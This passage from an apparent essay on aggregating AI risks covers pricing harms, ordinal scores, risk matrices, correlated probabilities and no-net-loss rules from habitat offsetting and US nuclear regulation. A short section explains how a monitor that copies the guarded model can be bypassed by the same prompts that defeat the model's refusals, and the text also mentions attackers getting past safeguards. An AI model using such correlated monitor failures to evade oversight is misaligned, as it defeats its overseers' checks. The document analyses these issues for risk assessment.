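Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the others, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the two methods gave similar probabilities, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the two methods' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help set priorities. Setting priorities this way also calls for caution, because a ranking of the nine scenarios would depend almost entirely on the simulated experts.

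The published models can't yet estimate the effect of a deployment change because they assume that attackers can use all of the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't adapt. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Suppose AI would add $50 million to yearly losses if every attacker could use it freely. A safeguard that cut the share of attackers who could use it freely from 80% to 50% would then save $15 million a year. The factor would be hard to estimate for logging, because logs may be used to detect attackers after they have gained access.

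The models count only economic harm, although the researchers acknowledge that cyber attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm. Their data-theft scenario is based partly on the real breach at Vastaamo, where a hacker blackmailed therapy patients. Dollar losses can include ransoms and repair costs, but not the patients' distress at having their therapy notes stolen.

### Comparisons across categories

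None of the nine models compares cyber risk with another category or estimates total cyber risk. Their designers hope to apply the method to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and they list comparing AI risks among its benefits. They also say the risk category can guide the choice of unit. A model of biological attacks might reasonably count deaths. Comparing it with the cyber models would then require a price per death, which neither contains.

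*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing kinds of harm. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft and nuclear plants. It traces the chains of events that lead to an accident and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. In the AI version, assessors trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools could each cause harm, and record their assumptions. They assign broad bands of likelihood and severity because there is too little data for exact probabilities. They then aggregate the estimates for all the assessed risks in a report card.

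Assessors who place a data leak and an epidemic on one severity scale implicitly set a rough exchange rate between them. Sorting likelihood and severity into wide bands also loses detail. If each band spans a factor of ten, a risk with a yearly likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and a toll between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths could represent anywhere from 0.1 to 10 expected deaths a year. A fall in cyber losses from $40 million to $25 million would probably stay within one band. The method is better suited to finding the largest risks than to measuring the effect of a modest deployment change.

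*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists comparison across domains among the tasks that current practice can't support. Many models cover only a few of the possible scenarios and so give only a lower bound, which can bias a net-risk account. If a developer's cyber model covers a third of the attacks that the logs would prevent, while its privacy model covers every leak, the total will make the logs look worse than they are. Jackson and colleagues also warn that small changes in assumptions can reverse a model's conclusions. They suggest running several models and checking whether they rank the options in the same order, even if the dollar figures differ.

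California's SB 53 uses two units of harm, deaths and dollars, without an exchange rate between them. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the law defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An event with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold. The two thresholds would be equivalent at $20 million a death, and at that rate the event's combined harm would be $1.7 billion.

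### Objections to pricing harm, and a reply

*AI for the People* (Fagan, Gong and Ulmer, 2026) recommends including AI risks in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This requires putting prices on harms, which many people object to. Willingness to pay depends on income, so prices based on it can undervalue harm to the poor. Governments commonly avoid this by using one value per death for the whole population, a decision based on fairness rather than evidence from people's spending.

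Privacy may not have a stable price. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that nobody could trace to them or a $12 card that recorded their purchases under their names, then offered to swap it for the other. About half of those who started with the untraceable card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for privacy. If the starting point matters that much for a gift card, a survey is unlikely to settle whether a leaked conversation is worth more or less than $300.

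Critics also object to treating harm as something a company may buy the right to cause. Users whose records leak did not agree to sell those records, and a lower net risk in the developer's accounting does not compensate them. Some philosophers go further and hold that certain harms cannot be priced at all.

The usual reply is that every decision implies some price. If the developer keeps the logs only for the cyber savings, it treats the harm from exposing a record as less than $300. If it deletes them, it treats the harm as greater. The developer still makes this choice if it leaves the number out, but inconsistencies become harder to notice. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) compared 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. Moving money from the most expensive to the cheapest would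 have saved more people with the same budget.

The reply is persuasive about consistency but too strong as an account of what people value. Britain's government made a train protection system compulsory in 1999 even though a cost-benefit analysis did not support it under the industry's test. That decision might imply a higher price for preventing a death, or it might reflect a wish to restore public confidence, which the analysis didn't count. Similarly, a developer that deletes its logs because it promised users it would may simply think it should keep its promise, and have no view on whether a record is worth $300.

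## Adding up risk scores and probabilities

Exchange rates convert measured quantities, such as dollars and exposed records. Many AI risk assessments contain levels instead, such as low, medium and high. Assessors often number the levels and add the numbers, but the result can depend entirely on which numbers they chose, even though the calculation looks like the weighted sum from decision theory. Adding probabilities causes different problems, because events can overlap or share a cause.

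### Levels that give only an order

A scale is ordinal if it gives the order of items but not the distance between them. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but nobody has established by how much. Suppose a deployment change lowers cyber misuse from level 4 to level 3 and raises privacy loss from level 2 to level 3. Three companies could number the same five levels differently:

| Numbers for the five levels | Cyber misuse | Privacy loss | Net change |
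|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| 1, 5, 9, 10, 11 | −1 | +4 | +3 |

All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, so they are equally consistent with what the assessors know. But after the change, the total risk score stays the same at one company, falls at another and rises at the third. Averaging the scores leads to the same disagreement, because an average is the sum divided by the number of categories. Multiplying them also gives conflicting results. The product rises from 8 to 9 with the numbering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 but stays at 16 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

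The sum would be meaningful if the numbers measured a quantity such as expected loss. If the levels stood for expected losses of $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion in both categories, the change would reduce expected losses by $900 million in one category and increase them by $90 million in the other.

Assessors can also avoid the arithmetic by looking only at the worst level. Here the worst level falls from 4 to 3, and it would still fall if the company numbered its levels differently, provided it used the same numbering for both categories. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest level found in any part of an assessment as an overall indicator. Using only the worst level still assumes that level 4 is equally bad in each category, and it misses any increase that stays below the worst level.

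### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating in each cell, usually shown by colour. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared such ratings with likelihood multiplied by severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It may give two very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk the higher one.

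A risk matrix might have two rows and two columns, with likelihood and severity each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A hazard is low if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above and high if both are. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates as medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. One with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates as low, although its expected loss is 0.14. Cox showed that if likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one. In that case, using the ratings to set priorities would be worse than choosing at random.

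This can happen when severe harms are rare and mild harms are frequent, which is a plausible pattern for AI. Chatbots often give wrong answers that do little damage, while a mass-casualty attack would be rare. Cox also showed that a matrix consistent with expected loss can't have the top rating anywhere in the row for the least likely hazards, because that row includes hazards with almost no chance of happening. A company that wants to flag unlikely catastrophes has to break this rule, and may have good reason to, but the colours then no longer show expected loss.

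### Which totals survive a change of units

Measured harms can be ranked, and the differences between them are meaningful, but their units are still arbitrary. That is why the raw sum for the agent logs had a different sign in dollars than in millions of dollars. The economists Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch studied this problem for environmental indices, which combine several kinds of pollution or damage. In *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (2003), they warned that many indicators in use can lead to contradictory conclusions about the state of the environment.

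Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices give a ranking that survives a change of units. The answer depends on whether zero has a natural meaning, as it does for deaths or dollars but not for temperatures in Celsius, and on whether the categories share a unit. Under mild technical assumptions, the results are:

| Zero point | Units | Indices whose ranking survives |
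|---|---|---|
| Natural | Different for each category | Weighted product |
| Natural | Shared | Many, including weighted sums and products |
| Arbitrary | Different for each category | None that uses more than one category |
| Arbitrary, but shared | Shared | Weighted sum |

A weighted product has the form

I = r₁^a₁ × r₂^a₂ × … × rₙ^aₙ,

where rᵢ is the risk in category i and aᵢ its weight. Counting r₁ in millions of dollars divides the index by the same amount for every option, so their order stays the same. A weighted sum of dollars and records has no such protection if its weights are bare percentages, such as 60% for cyber and 40% for privacy. The weights in the section on exchange rates avoid the problem because they have units of their own. If a company starts to count records in thousands, a price of $180 a record becomes $180,000 per thousand records and the total doesn't change.

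Comparisons based on a product don't depend on the units used, but the product can still be a poor measure of harm. Keeping agent logs for 30 days reduces cyber losses from $40 million to $25 million (a factor of 0.625) and raises exposed records from 10,000 to 60,000 (a factor of 6). With equal weights of one half, the index is multiplied by √(0.625 × 6), or about 1.94, so keeping the logs looks much worse. But if the service already exposed 100,000 records a year, the same 50,000 extra records would multiply that figure by only 1.5. The index would fall by about 3%, and keeping the logs would look like an improvement. A company with poor privacy protection could therefore expose more people with less effect on its score. The product is also zero if any category has zero risk, however large the other risks are.

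*Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) says that the weighted product also has the advantage of penalising uneven results. Its example of an index that uses the weighted product is the United Nations' Human Development Index, where higher scores are better. When higher scores are worse, as with risks, the weighted product favours uneven results instead. Two risks scored 5 and 5 have a geometric mean of 5, while risks scored 1 and 9 have a geometric mean of 3, so the profile with the severe risk looks safer.

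A developer can avoid this reversal by scoring safety instead of risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a proposal for use with the EU's Code of Practice, does so with the formula

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

Here s is a model's safety score, c is its capability on a public index of AI performance, and w is a weight that users choose. The formula multiplies its terms, but its ranking of models can depend on the capability scale. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50, and model B has 60 and 30. With w = 0.5, B scores higher, at 64.8 to A's 63.2. If every capability score were halved, A would score higher, at 77.5 to B's 71.4. Ebert and Welsch's result for products does not apply because the formula subtracts capability from 100, which moves the zero point.

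### Scores in current AI frameworks

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz et al., 2024) reviews twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. It identifies three numerical rules for combining dimensions: take the highest score, take the average, or add some scores and subtract others. None of these rules weights the dimensions by how people would use the system. Most of the numbers come from verbal ratings. For example, one framework gives 1 point for "little to no impact" on people's rights and 2 for a "moderate" impact. The paper does not propose its own sum, and concludes that a weighted, context-sensitive formula needs more research.

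Other researchers have published formulas anyway. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action an AI agent might take, such as submitting a form, with

γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_{c|d} × s_{c,d}).

The score s_{c,d} is the risk, from 0 to 1, on dimension d (such as privacy) in context c (such as an untrusted website). A language model assigns the scores, and people can review them. The weights p_{c|d} add up to 1 within each dimension, and u_d is the dimension's importance. Dividing the weighted sum of the scores by the sum of the u_d and multiplying by 100 gives a total between 0 and 100. Under the sample rules, the agent may act on its own below 30, needs safeguards between 30 and 60, and has to ask a person above 60.

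This sum is meaningful only if a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is as bad as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and a privacy score of 0.8 is as bad as a consent score of 0.8 when the two have equal weight. The method ensures neither. In the main example, an agent that signs up for websites gets a total of 58, with scores of 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. The total would be 58 if all five dimensions had equal weights and the remaining two both scored 0.415. In that case, replacing every score with its square root would keep the scores in the same order but raise the total to 75, and the agent would have to ask a person.

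Averaging also hides severe risks. If one of ten equally weighted dimensions has the worst possible score, 1, and the other nine score 0.2, the total is 28 and the sample rules let the agent proceed. Satta Chiris and Mishra provide a variance measure to catch such cases and recommend reviewing the outliers, so a company has to enforce that check as well as the thresholds. Satta Chiris and Mishra also suggest giving dangers specific to an action only 10% of the weight, so even the most serious one can add at most 10 points.

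The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) deals with this better. Assessors score up to twelve dimensions from 1 to 3 and average those that apply, but they also keep the highest score for use in the final rating. The average alone would be unreliable because it depends on how many dimensions apply. A system with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17, but if eight of the dimensions scored 1 didn't apply, the average would rise to 1.5 without the system being any more dangerous.

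NVIDIA, the chipmaker, multiplies as well as adds. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the company's score for each hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". The other four factors are 0.5, 1 or 2, so the score runs from 1 to 64. NVIDIA wants engineers to use the score to compare different kinds of risk and decide on trade-offs. But the formula makes a high probability only four times as large as a very low one, when the real ratio could be a million. And duration and speed of onset, the two factors that represent severity, don't include the number of people harmed. The sudden death of one person and the sudden deaths of a million are both permanent and instantaneous, so they get the same severity.

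Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact score for a single risk is not very informative, and argue that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more useful. That may be reasonable for two versions of one model that differ in a single factor, but when a change improves some factors and worsens others, the choice of numbers can determine which version scores as riskier. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) offer a suitable test in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, which is that a difference between two models' values should indicate something meaningful about their risks. A sum of arbitrary numbers can fail this test even if it is repeatable and easy to explain.

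*AI Harmonics* (2025) takes the view that agreement on numerical measures is nearly impossible for harms as different as mental distress and damaged reputations, so it uses an index designed for ordered levels of severity. Some ordered data can be compared without assigning numbers to the levels. If the share of incidents at or above each level is at least as large in one group as in another, and larger for at least one level, the first group's incidents are more severe on average under any numbers that rise with severity. If the first group's share is larger at some levels and smaller at others, the result depends on the numbers chosen.

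### Probabilities that overlap or share a cause

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equally severe intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

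These probabilities shouldn't be added together, because eighteen chances of 10% would make 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their result doesn't imply a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they asked about each risk separately and the outcomes are probably correlated.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how the risks are related. As an illustration, not a finding of the study, suppose each of the 18 risks has a probability of exactly 10%. If all 18 catastrophes happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. It could be higher still if one catastrophe made the others less likely. In every case, the sum of the probabilities, 1.8, is the expected number of catastrophes, not the probability of at least one.

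Reductions in risk can't simply be added up either. In a second scenario, where organisations and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the estimates fell by 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 10 for competitive dynamics and 8 for misalignment. These falls add up to 37 points, but if the four risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall by only about 23 points, from 57% to 34%. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, it would fall by about 10 points.

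Double counting is a separate mistake, in which the same event appears under two headings. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could belong both to "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) and to "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%). The rule for two events is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If, for example, 15 percentage points were counted under both headings, the chance of either would be 27.5%, not 42.5%. An assessor can prevent double counting by listing specific events and assigning each to one category. Separate events can still be dependent, however, because they can have a common cause.

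Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure. Safeguards can have the same weakness. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, stresses that the failures of backup systems should be as independent as possible, and uses the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

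Suppose a model's refusals fail against 10% of attacks, and a monitor that checks its answers also fails against 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the monitor is a copy of the model, a prompt that gets past one will often get past the other. If the monitor misses half the attacks that get past the refusals, 5% of all attacks get past both. Testing each safeguard separately would show a 10% failure rate for each in both cases.

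These estimates need caution even when used individually. The study's percentages are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues say small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They also doubt that harms at the same level of their five-level severity scale are equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

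### Equal averages with different worst outcomes

On the severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both averaged 3.49, but their estimated chances of catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may not be real, but two risks can have the same average severity and different chances of catastrophe. Paté-Cornell writes that an expected loss is not enough for a decision-maker who gives more weight to extreme outcomes, and that analysts should include those outcomes even when they look improbable.

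One way to give rare, severe losses more weight is to use expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst outcomes. With a 1% cut-off, it is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Small frauds that total $10 million every year have an expected shortfall of $10 million. A once-in-a-century attack that costs $1 billion has the same expected annual loss but an expected shortfall of $1 billion.

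Dependence affects expected shortfall even when it leaves the expected loss unchanged. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion fraud and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion malware attack:

| How the two losses occur | Expected loss a year | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Independently | $20 million | $1.01 billion |
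| Always in the same year | $20 million | $2 billion |

If the developer replaces separate filters for fraud and malware with a single filter that is just as reliable against each, the risk in each category and the expected total stay the same. But if the new filter fails against both threats at once, the expected shortfall almost doubles. Comparing the categories one at a time would miss this, so the developer has to estimate the two losses together.

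The cut-off has to be extreme enough to capture the outcome in question, and data on such outcomes are scarce. If a mass-casualty event is again valued at $10 trillion, the agent logs lower the expected loss by only $10 million a year on the central estimate, but they lower expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, by about $1 billion. That second reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about $20 billion, so expected shortfall depends even more than the expected total on the least certain entry.

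## No-net-loss rules: letting a reduction pay for an increase

Regulators in several fields use no-net-loss rules, which let a company cause more harm in one place if it prevents at least as much elsewhere. These rules don't rely on a single total for all harms. Builders in many countries may destroy habitat if they restore or protect habitat somewhere else, and US nuclear plants may relax one precaution while strengthening another. The rules differ mainly in which reductions they allow to offset an increase.

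### What counts as an offset

In the simplest form, a company must show that

D ≥ m × I,

where I is the increase, D is the reduction offered as an offset, and m is a multiplier of at least 1. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what may count towards D, and biodiversity offsetting has the longest experience with that.

Under a like-for-like rule, a builder who fills in a marsh has to replace it with marsh elsewhere. This avoids the need for an exchange rate between kinds of habitat, although two marshes are never quite the same and somebody still has to choose a measure, such as area. A looser rule lets the builder offset the loss with woodland, but the regulator then needs an exchange rate between marsh and woodland. In AI, a like-for-like rule would let a developer offset extra leaks of user data only by preventing other leaks.

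An offset is additional if it would not have happened anyway. The refrigerant factories that produced extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it failed this condition, and so would an AI developer that claimed credit for a filter it had already planned. Additionality is hardest to judge when the offset protects something that already exists. Suppose a mining company protects 100 hectares of forest for 20 years and earns credit for 33 hectares by claiming that the forest would otherwise have shrunk by 2% a year. If the forest would really have shrunk by only 0.5% a year, protection saved less than 10 hectares and the credit is more than three times too large. Nobody can observe the forest that would have existed without protection, so the regulator has to estimate it from similar forests.

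Multipliers compensate for the risk that offsets fail. If a restored marsh has a 50% chance of surviving, a builder who destroys 10 hectares must restore 20 to replace them on average. But if those 20 hectares are one-hectare sites that survive or fail independently, the chance that at least 10 survive is only 59%. With 30 sites, it is 98%. If one drought would kill all the sites together, the chance stays at 50% however many the builder adds. AI safeguards that share a weakness have the same problem.

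Offsets also take time. A builder can clear a wood in a week, but its replacement may need decades to mature. England's official measure of habitat value reduces the credit for each year of waiting, so a habitat that takes ten years to reach its intended condition earns about 70% of the full amount. An AI developer's delay could be shorter but still cause losses. If a new payment tool adds $12 million a year in fraud losses from January, and a safeguard that prevents the same amount each year arrives in July, victims lose an extra $6 million in the meantime. The safeguard only offsets new losses from July onward, so it doesn't make up for the earlier ones.

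An offset may not last as long as the damage. English law requires builders to maintain most off-site habitat gains for at least 30 years, but the houses will probably stand longer. AI safeguards can disappear much sooner, since a developer may replace a filter in the next update while keeping the feature whose risk it was meant to offset.

### The record of biodiversity offsets

Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *The Ecological Outcomes of Biodiversity Offsets under "No Net Loss" Policies*. Their search found 15,715 articles, but only 32 reports included observed outcomes for habitats or species. Those reports covered more than 300,000 hectares of offsets. About a third of the policies and individual offsets achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands.

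Even that third may be an overestimate, because most of the studies measured area, and a hectare of new marsh can support far less wildlife than the hectare it replaces. The most common explanation given for success was a high multiplier. None of the four forest studies found that offsets had achieved no net loss, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues also found no case where protecting existing habitat had achieved it.

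Later studies have had mixed results. Katie Devenish and colleagues (2022), in *On Track to Achieve No Net Loss of Forest at Madagascar's Biggest Mine*, compared protected forests near the Ambatovy mine with similar unprotected ones. They found that the company was on course to prevent as much deforestation as the mine had caused, and the result held up under many alternative versions of the analysis. This is good evidence that protecting existing habitat can offset a loss of forest area, but it doesn't show that the same species survived.

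In *Evaluating the Impact of Biodiversity Offsetting on Native Vegetation* (2023), zu Ermgassen and colleagues studied a scheme in Victoria, Australia, that paid landowners to protect vegetation or let it regrow. The regrowth sites gained more woody vegetation than physically similar land outside the scheme. The gain was smaller when the researchers compared the sites with land whose owners joined the scheme later, and it disappeared when they removed a single outlying property. Owners who volunteer apparently tend to look after their land anyway. The researchers detected no effect from protecting existing vegetation.

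An AI regulator could face the same problem. Developers that volunteer for a safety scheme may be those that would have introduced the safeguards anyway, so comparing them with developers outside the scheme would make it look more effective than it is. The Australian researchers could use aerial and satellite data to see how much vegetation remained, but a regulator usually has no comparable data on the attacks that a safeguard prevented.

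### Globally at least as good

Railways apply a simpler rule to a new system as a whole. In France, engineers follow the principle GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new transport system must offer a level of safety at least as good overall as that of an equivalent existing system. In symbols,

R₁(new) + … + Rₙ(new) ≤ R₁(old) + … + Rₙ(old),

where each R is the risk from one hazard. "Globally" here means "taken as a whole", so one hazard may get worse.

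A city that automates a metro line might expect deaths from collisions to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 a year, and deaths from accidents at the doors and platform edge to rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The total falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the line passes a no-net-loss rule even though one risk triples. Engineers can add the two risks because both are measured in expected deaths per year.

IEC 31010, an international standard that Ziosi and colleagues describe as guidance on choosing risk assessment techniques, includes a general version of the no-net-loss rule called "globally at least equivalent". Under this rule, a higher risk from one source is acceptable if risks from other sources fall by at least as much. Germany expects automated cars to meet a related standard, a "positive risk balance", which means causing less harm overall than human drivers.

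GAMAB has some advantages as a rule for AI. People don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, because they only compare a new system with one they already accept. Each new system must also be at least as safe as the old one, which prevents the series of small increases in risk that a rule tolerating minor worsening could allow. But the comparison needs an equivalent system, and an AI agent is much less similar to the chatbot it replaces than a new metro line is to an old one.

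It also matters whether the company measures risk per use or in total. Suppose an update to a chatbot cuts seriously harmful answers from 10 to 6 per million conversations, but also attracts enough use to raise conversations from 100 million to 200 million a month. Harmful answers then rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a month, so the new version harms more people even though each conversation is safer. Rail engineers can defend a rate per journey because most extra passengers would otherwise have travelled another way, often a more dangerous one. Many extra chatbot conversations replace nothing dangerous, so for AI the total deserves at least as much attention as the rate.

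### How US nuclear plants trade one risk for another

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much more detailed rules. Its *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how a plant's owner can use risk estimates to justify a change to its licence conditions. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998. Owners may use other methods if those methods can support the same legal findings.

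The guide relies on two measures. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per year of a reactor's operation that severely damage the fuel. Large early release frequency (LERF) counts only accidents that release radioactive material rapidly, before emergency measures such as evacuation take effect, so that people nearby could soon fall ill or die. The NRC uses CDF as a stand-in for a person's risk of dying later from cancer and LERF for the risk of dying soon after an accident. Both derive from its safety goals, which cap a plant's contribution at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

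Section C.2.4 sorts proposed increases into three regions. The figures below are accidents per million reactor-years:

| Region | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers it without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if total CDF is below 100 and total LERF is below 10 |
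| I | Above 10 | Above 1 | Would not normally consider it |

A proposal has to meet the limits on both measures, and a clear decrease meets them automatically. The treatment of an increase depends on how safe the plant already is. In Region III, the owner can usually skip calculating total risk, but if there are signs that total CDF is well above 100, the NRC expects the owner to focus on lowering it.

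Besides meeting the numerical risk limits, a proposal must comply with existing regulations, keep sufficient safety margins, include monitoring of its effects and preserve "defence in depth". Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, from sturdy design to evacuation, so that no single failure leads to disaster. An owner can't remove a layer just because the calculated risk stays low. The NRC writes that it could in theory have designed a more generous system, but chose to allow only small increases because estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

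#### A combined change with numbers

The owner of a nuclear plant may submit several changes together and ask the NRC to judge their net effect on risk. If any of them raises risk, the owner must quantify the effect of each change separately and address the uncertainty in each estimate.

Consider an invented plant with a total CDF of 40 per million reactor-years. Ten of these accidents would come from blackouts, in which the plant loses power from the grid and both of its backup diesel generators fail. The grid connection fails once in 50 years, each generator fails 5% of the time, and operators fail to restore power in time in 20% of blackouts:

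0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001, or 10 per million.

The owner wants to allow longer repairs to the diesel generators while the reactor is running. Each generator's chance of failing or being unavailable would then rise to 6%. To offset this, the owner would buy a portable generator that could prevent 40% of the remaining accidents.

| Plan | Core damage from blackouts, per million reactor-years | Change |
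|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.0 | |
| Longer repairs only | 14.4 | +4.4 |
| Portable generator only | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| Both | 8.6 | −1.4 |

Longer repairs alone would put the proposal in Region II. Adding the separate effects of the two changes gives a net increase of 0.4, but making both changes together lowers risk by 1.4. The portable generator prevents more accidents when the diesel generators are less reliable, because it prevents 40% of 14.4 instead of 40% of 10. This is why the NRC requires the owner to explain how the changes relate to each other and how the risk model represents that relationship.

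If one in ten blackout accidents caused a large early release, longer repairs alone would raise LERF by 0.44, while the combination would lower it by about 0.14. The plan therefore passes on both measures. The calculation assumes that the two diesel generators fail independently. If a flood could disable both, the true figures would be higher, and a portable generator stored in the same building might not help.

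#### Trades that the NRC restricts

Lowering total risk isn't enough to get a combined change approved. The NRC says the changes should be related, for example by affecting the same system or the same sequence of events in an accident, though it doesn't rule out unrelated changes. A combination that includes an increase should not raise the risk from any accident sequence that is already significant, make a minor sequence significant, or create a significant new one.

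Under the guide, owners also should not offset higher risks from likelier events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements for unlikely ones, such as an earthquake. This applies even if both events affect the same safety function.

Suppose the invented plant reinforces a water tank against earthquakes instead of buying the portable generator. In its model, this prevents 5 accidents per million reactor-years, while longer repairs add 4.4. The total falls by 0.6, but the plan violates the guidance because it raises blackout risk by 44% and offsets that increase by reducing the risk from a much rarer event.

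Such a restriction makes good statistical sense. Engineers have seen many power failures, so they can estimate the increase fairly well, but they have little data on how the plant would behave in an extreme earthquake. The NRC notes that analysts often treat less important hazards more conservatively, erring towards overstating the danger. Overstating a danger also overstates the benefit of reducing it. If the earthquake risk were really half the estimate, the tank would prevent 2.5 accidents instead of 5, and the plan would add 1.9 accidents to the total.

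The restriction can block a real improvement. If the earthquake estimate is right, the plant would be slightly safer with the trade than without it. The owner could still reinforce the tank without changing the repair rules, but it may be unwilling to pay for the work if it gets nothing in return.

The guidance still applies after an offset is in place. If the owner wanted to remove the portable generator five years later, it would have to examine whether the original combination was still acceptable. The NRC also calls for tracking the cumulative effect of successive changes. Ten changes that each added 0.9 to CDF would all fall in Region III, but together they would add 9, close to the upper limit of Region II. An AI developer that compares each update only with the previous version has no record of this cumulative effect.

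The NRC deliberately blurs the region boundaries and looks more closely at proposals near them. An owner may argue that a proposal belongs in a more lenient region because the model leaves out some of its benefits. The NRC warns that the model may also leave out harms, such as a greater burden on operators.

#### What changed in 2026

The 2018 version of the guide was still current in July 2026, when the NRC used it as a basis for a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal concerns changes that owners make without asking for approval. Owners may currently make such a change only if, among other conditions, it does not cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or equipment failures. The proposal would let them use CDF and LERF to show that a change meets this condition.

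The numerical limits would be tighter than those of Region III. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a change would have to add less than 0.5 per million reactor-years to CDF and less than 0.05 to LERF. Total CDF would have to stay below 100 per million reactor-years and total LERF below 10. The owner's risk model would need to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have found the model acceptable in an earlier application.

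The committee supported the proposal. Owners would have to document that they had maintained safety margins and defence in depth, but the committee found that the draft guidance gave them few criteria for deciding whether they had. NRC staff currently check that judgement when they review an application. The committee recommended that inspectors concentrate on it in their early audits of changes that owners approve themselves. AI developers that assess their own updates are in a similar position, but most have no inspector to check their judgement.

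Other documents from 2026 extend the existing system. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) endorses an industry method for evaluating changes at plants that use a newer licensing approach. In August, the commission asked for comments on two drafts. *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026) would supplement current guidance for staff who review risk assessments, and *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) covers how to develop broader measures of risk.

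### The agent logs under the reactor rules

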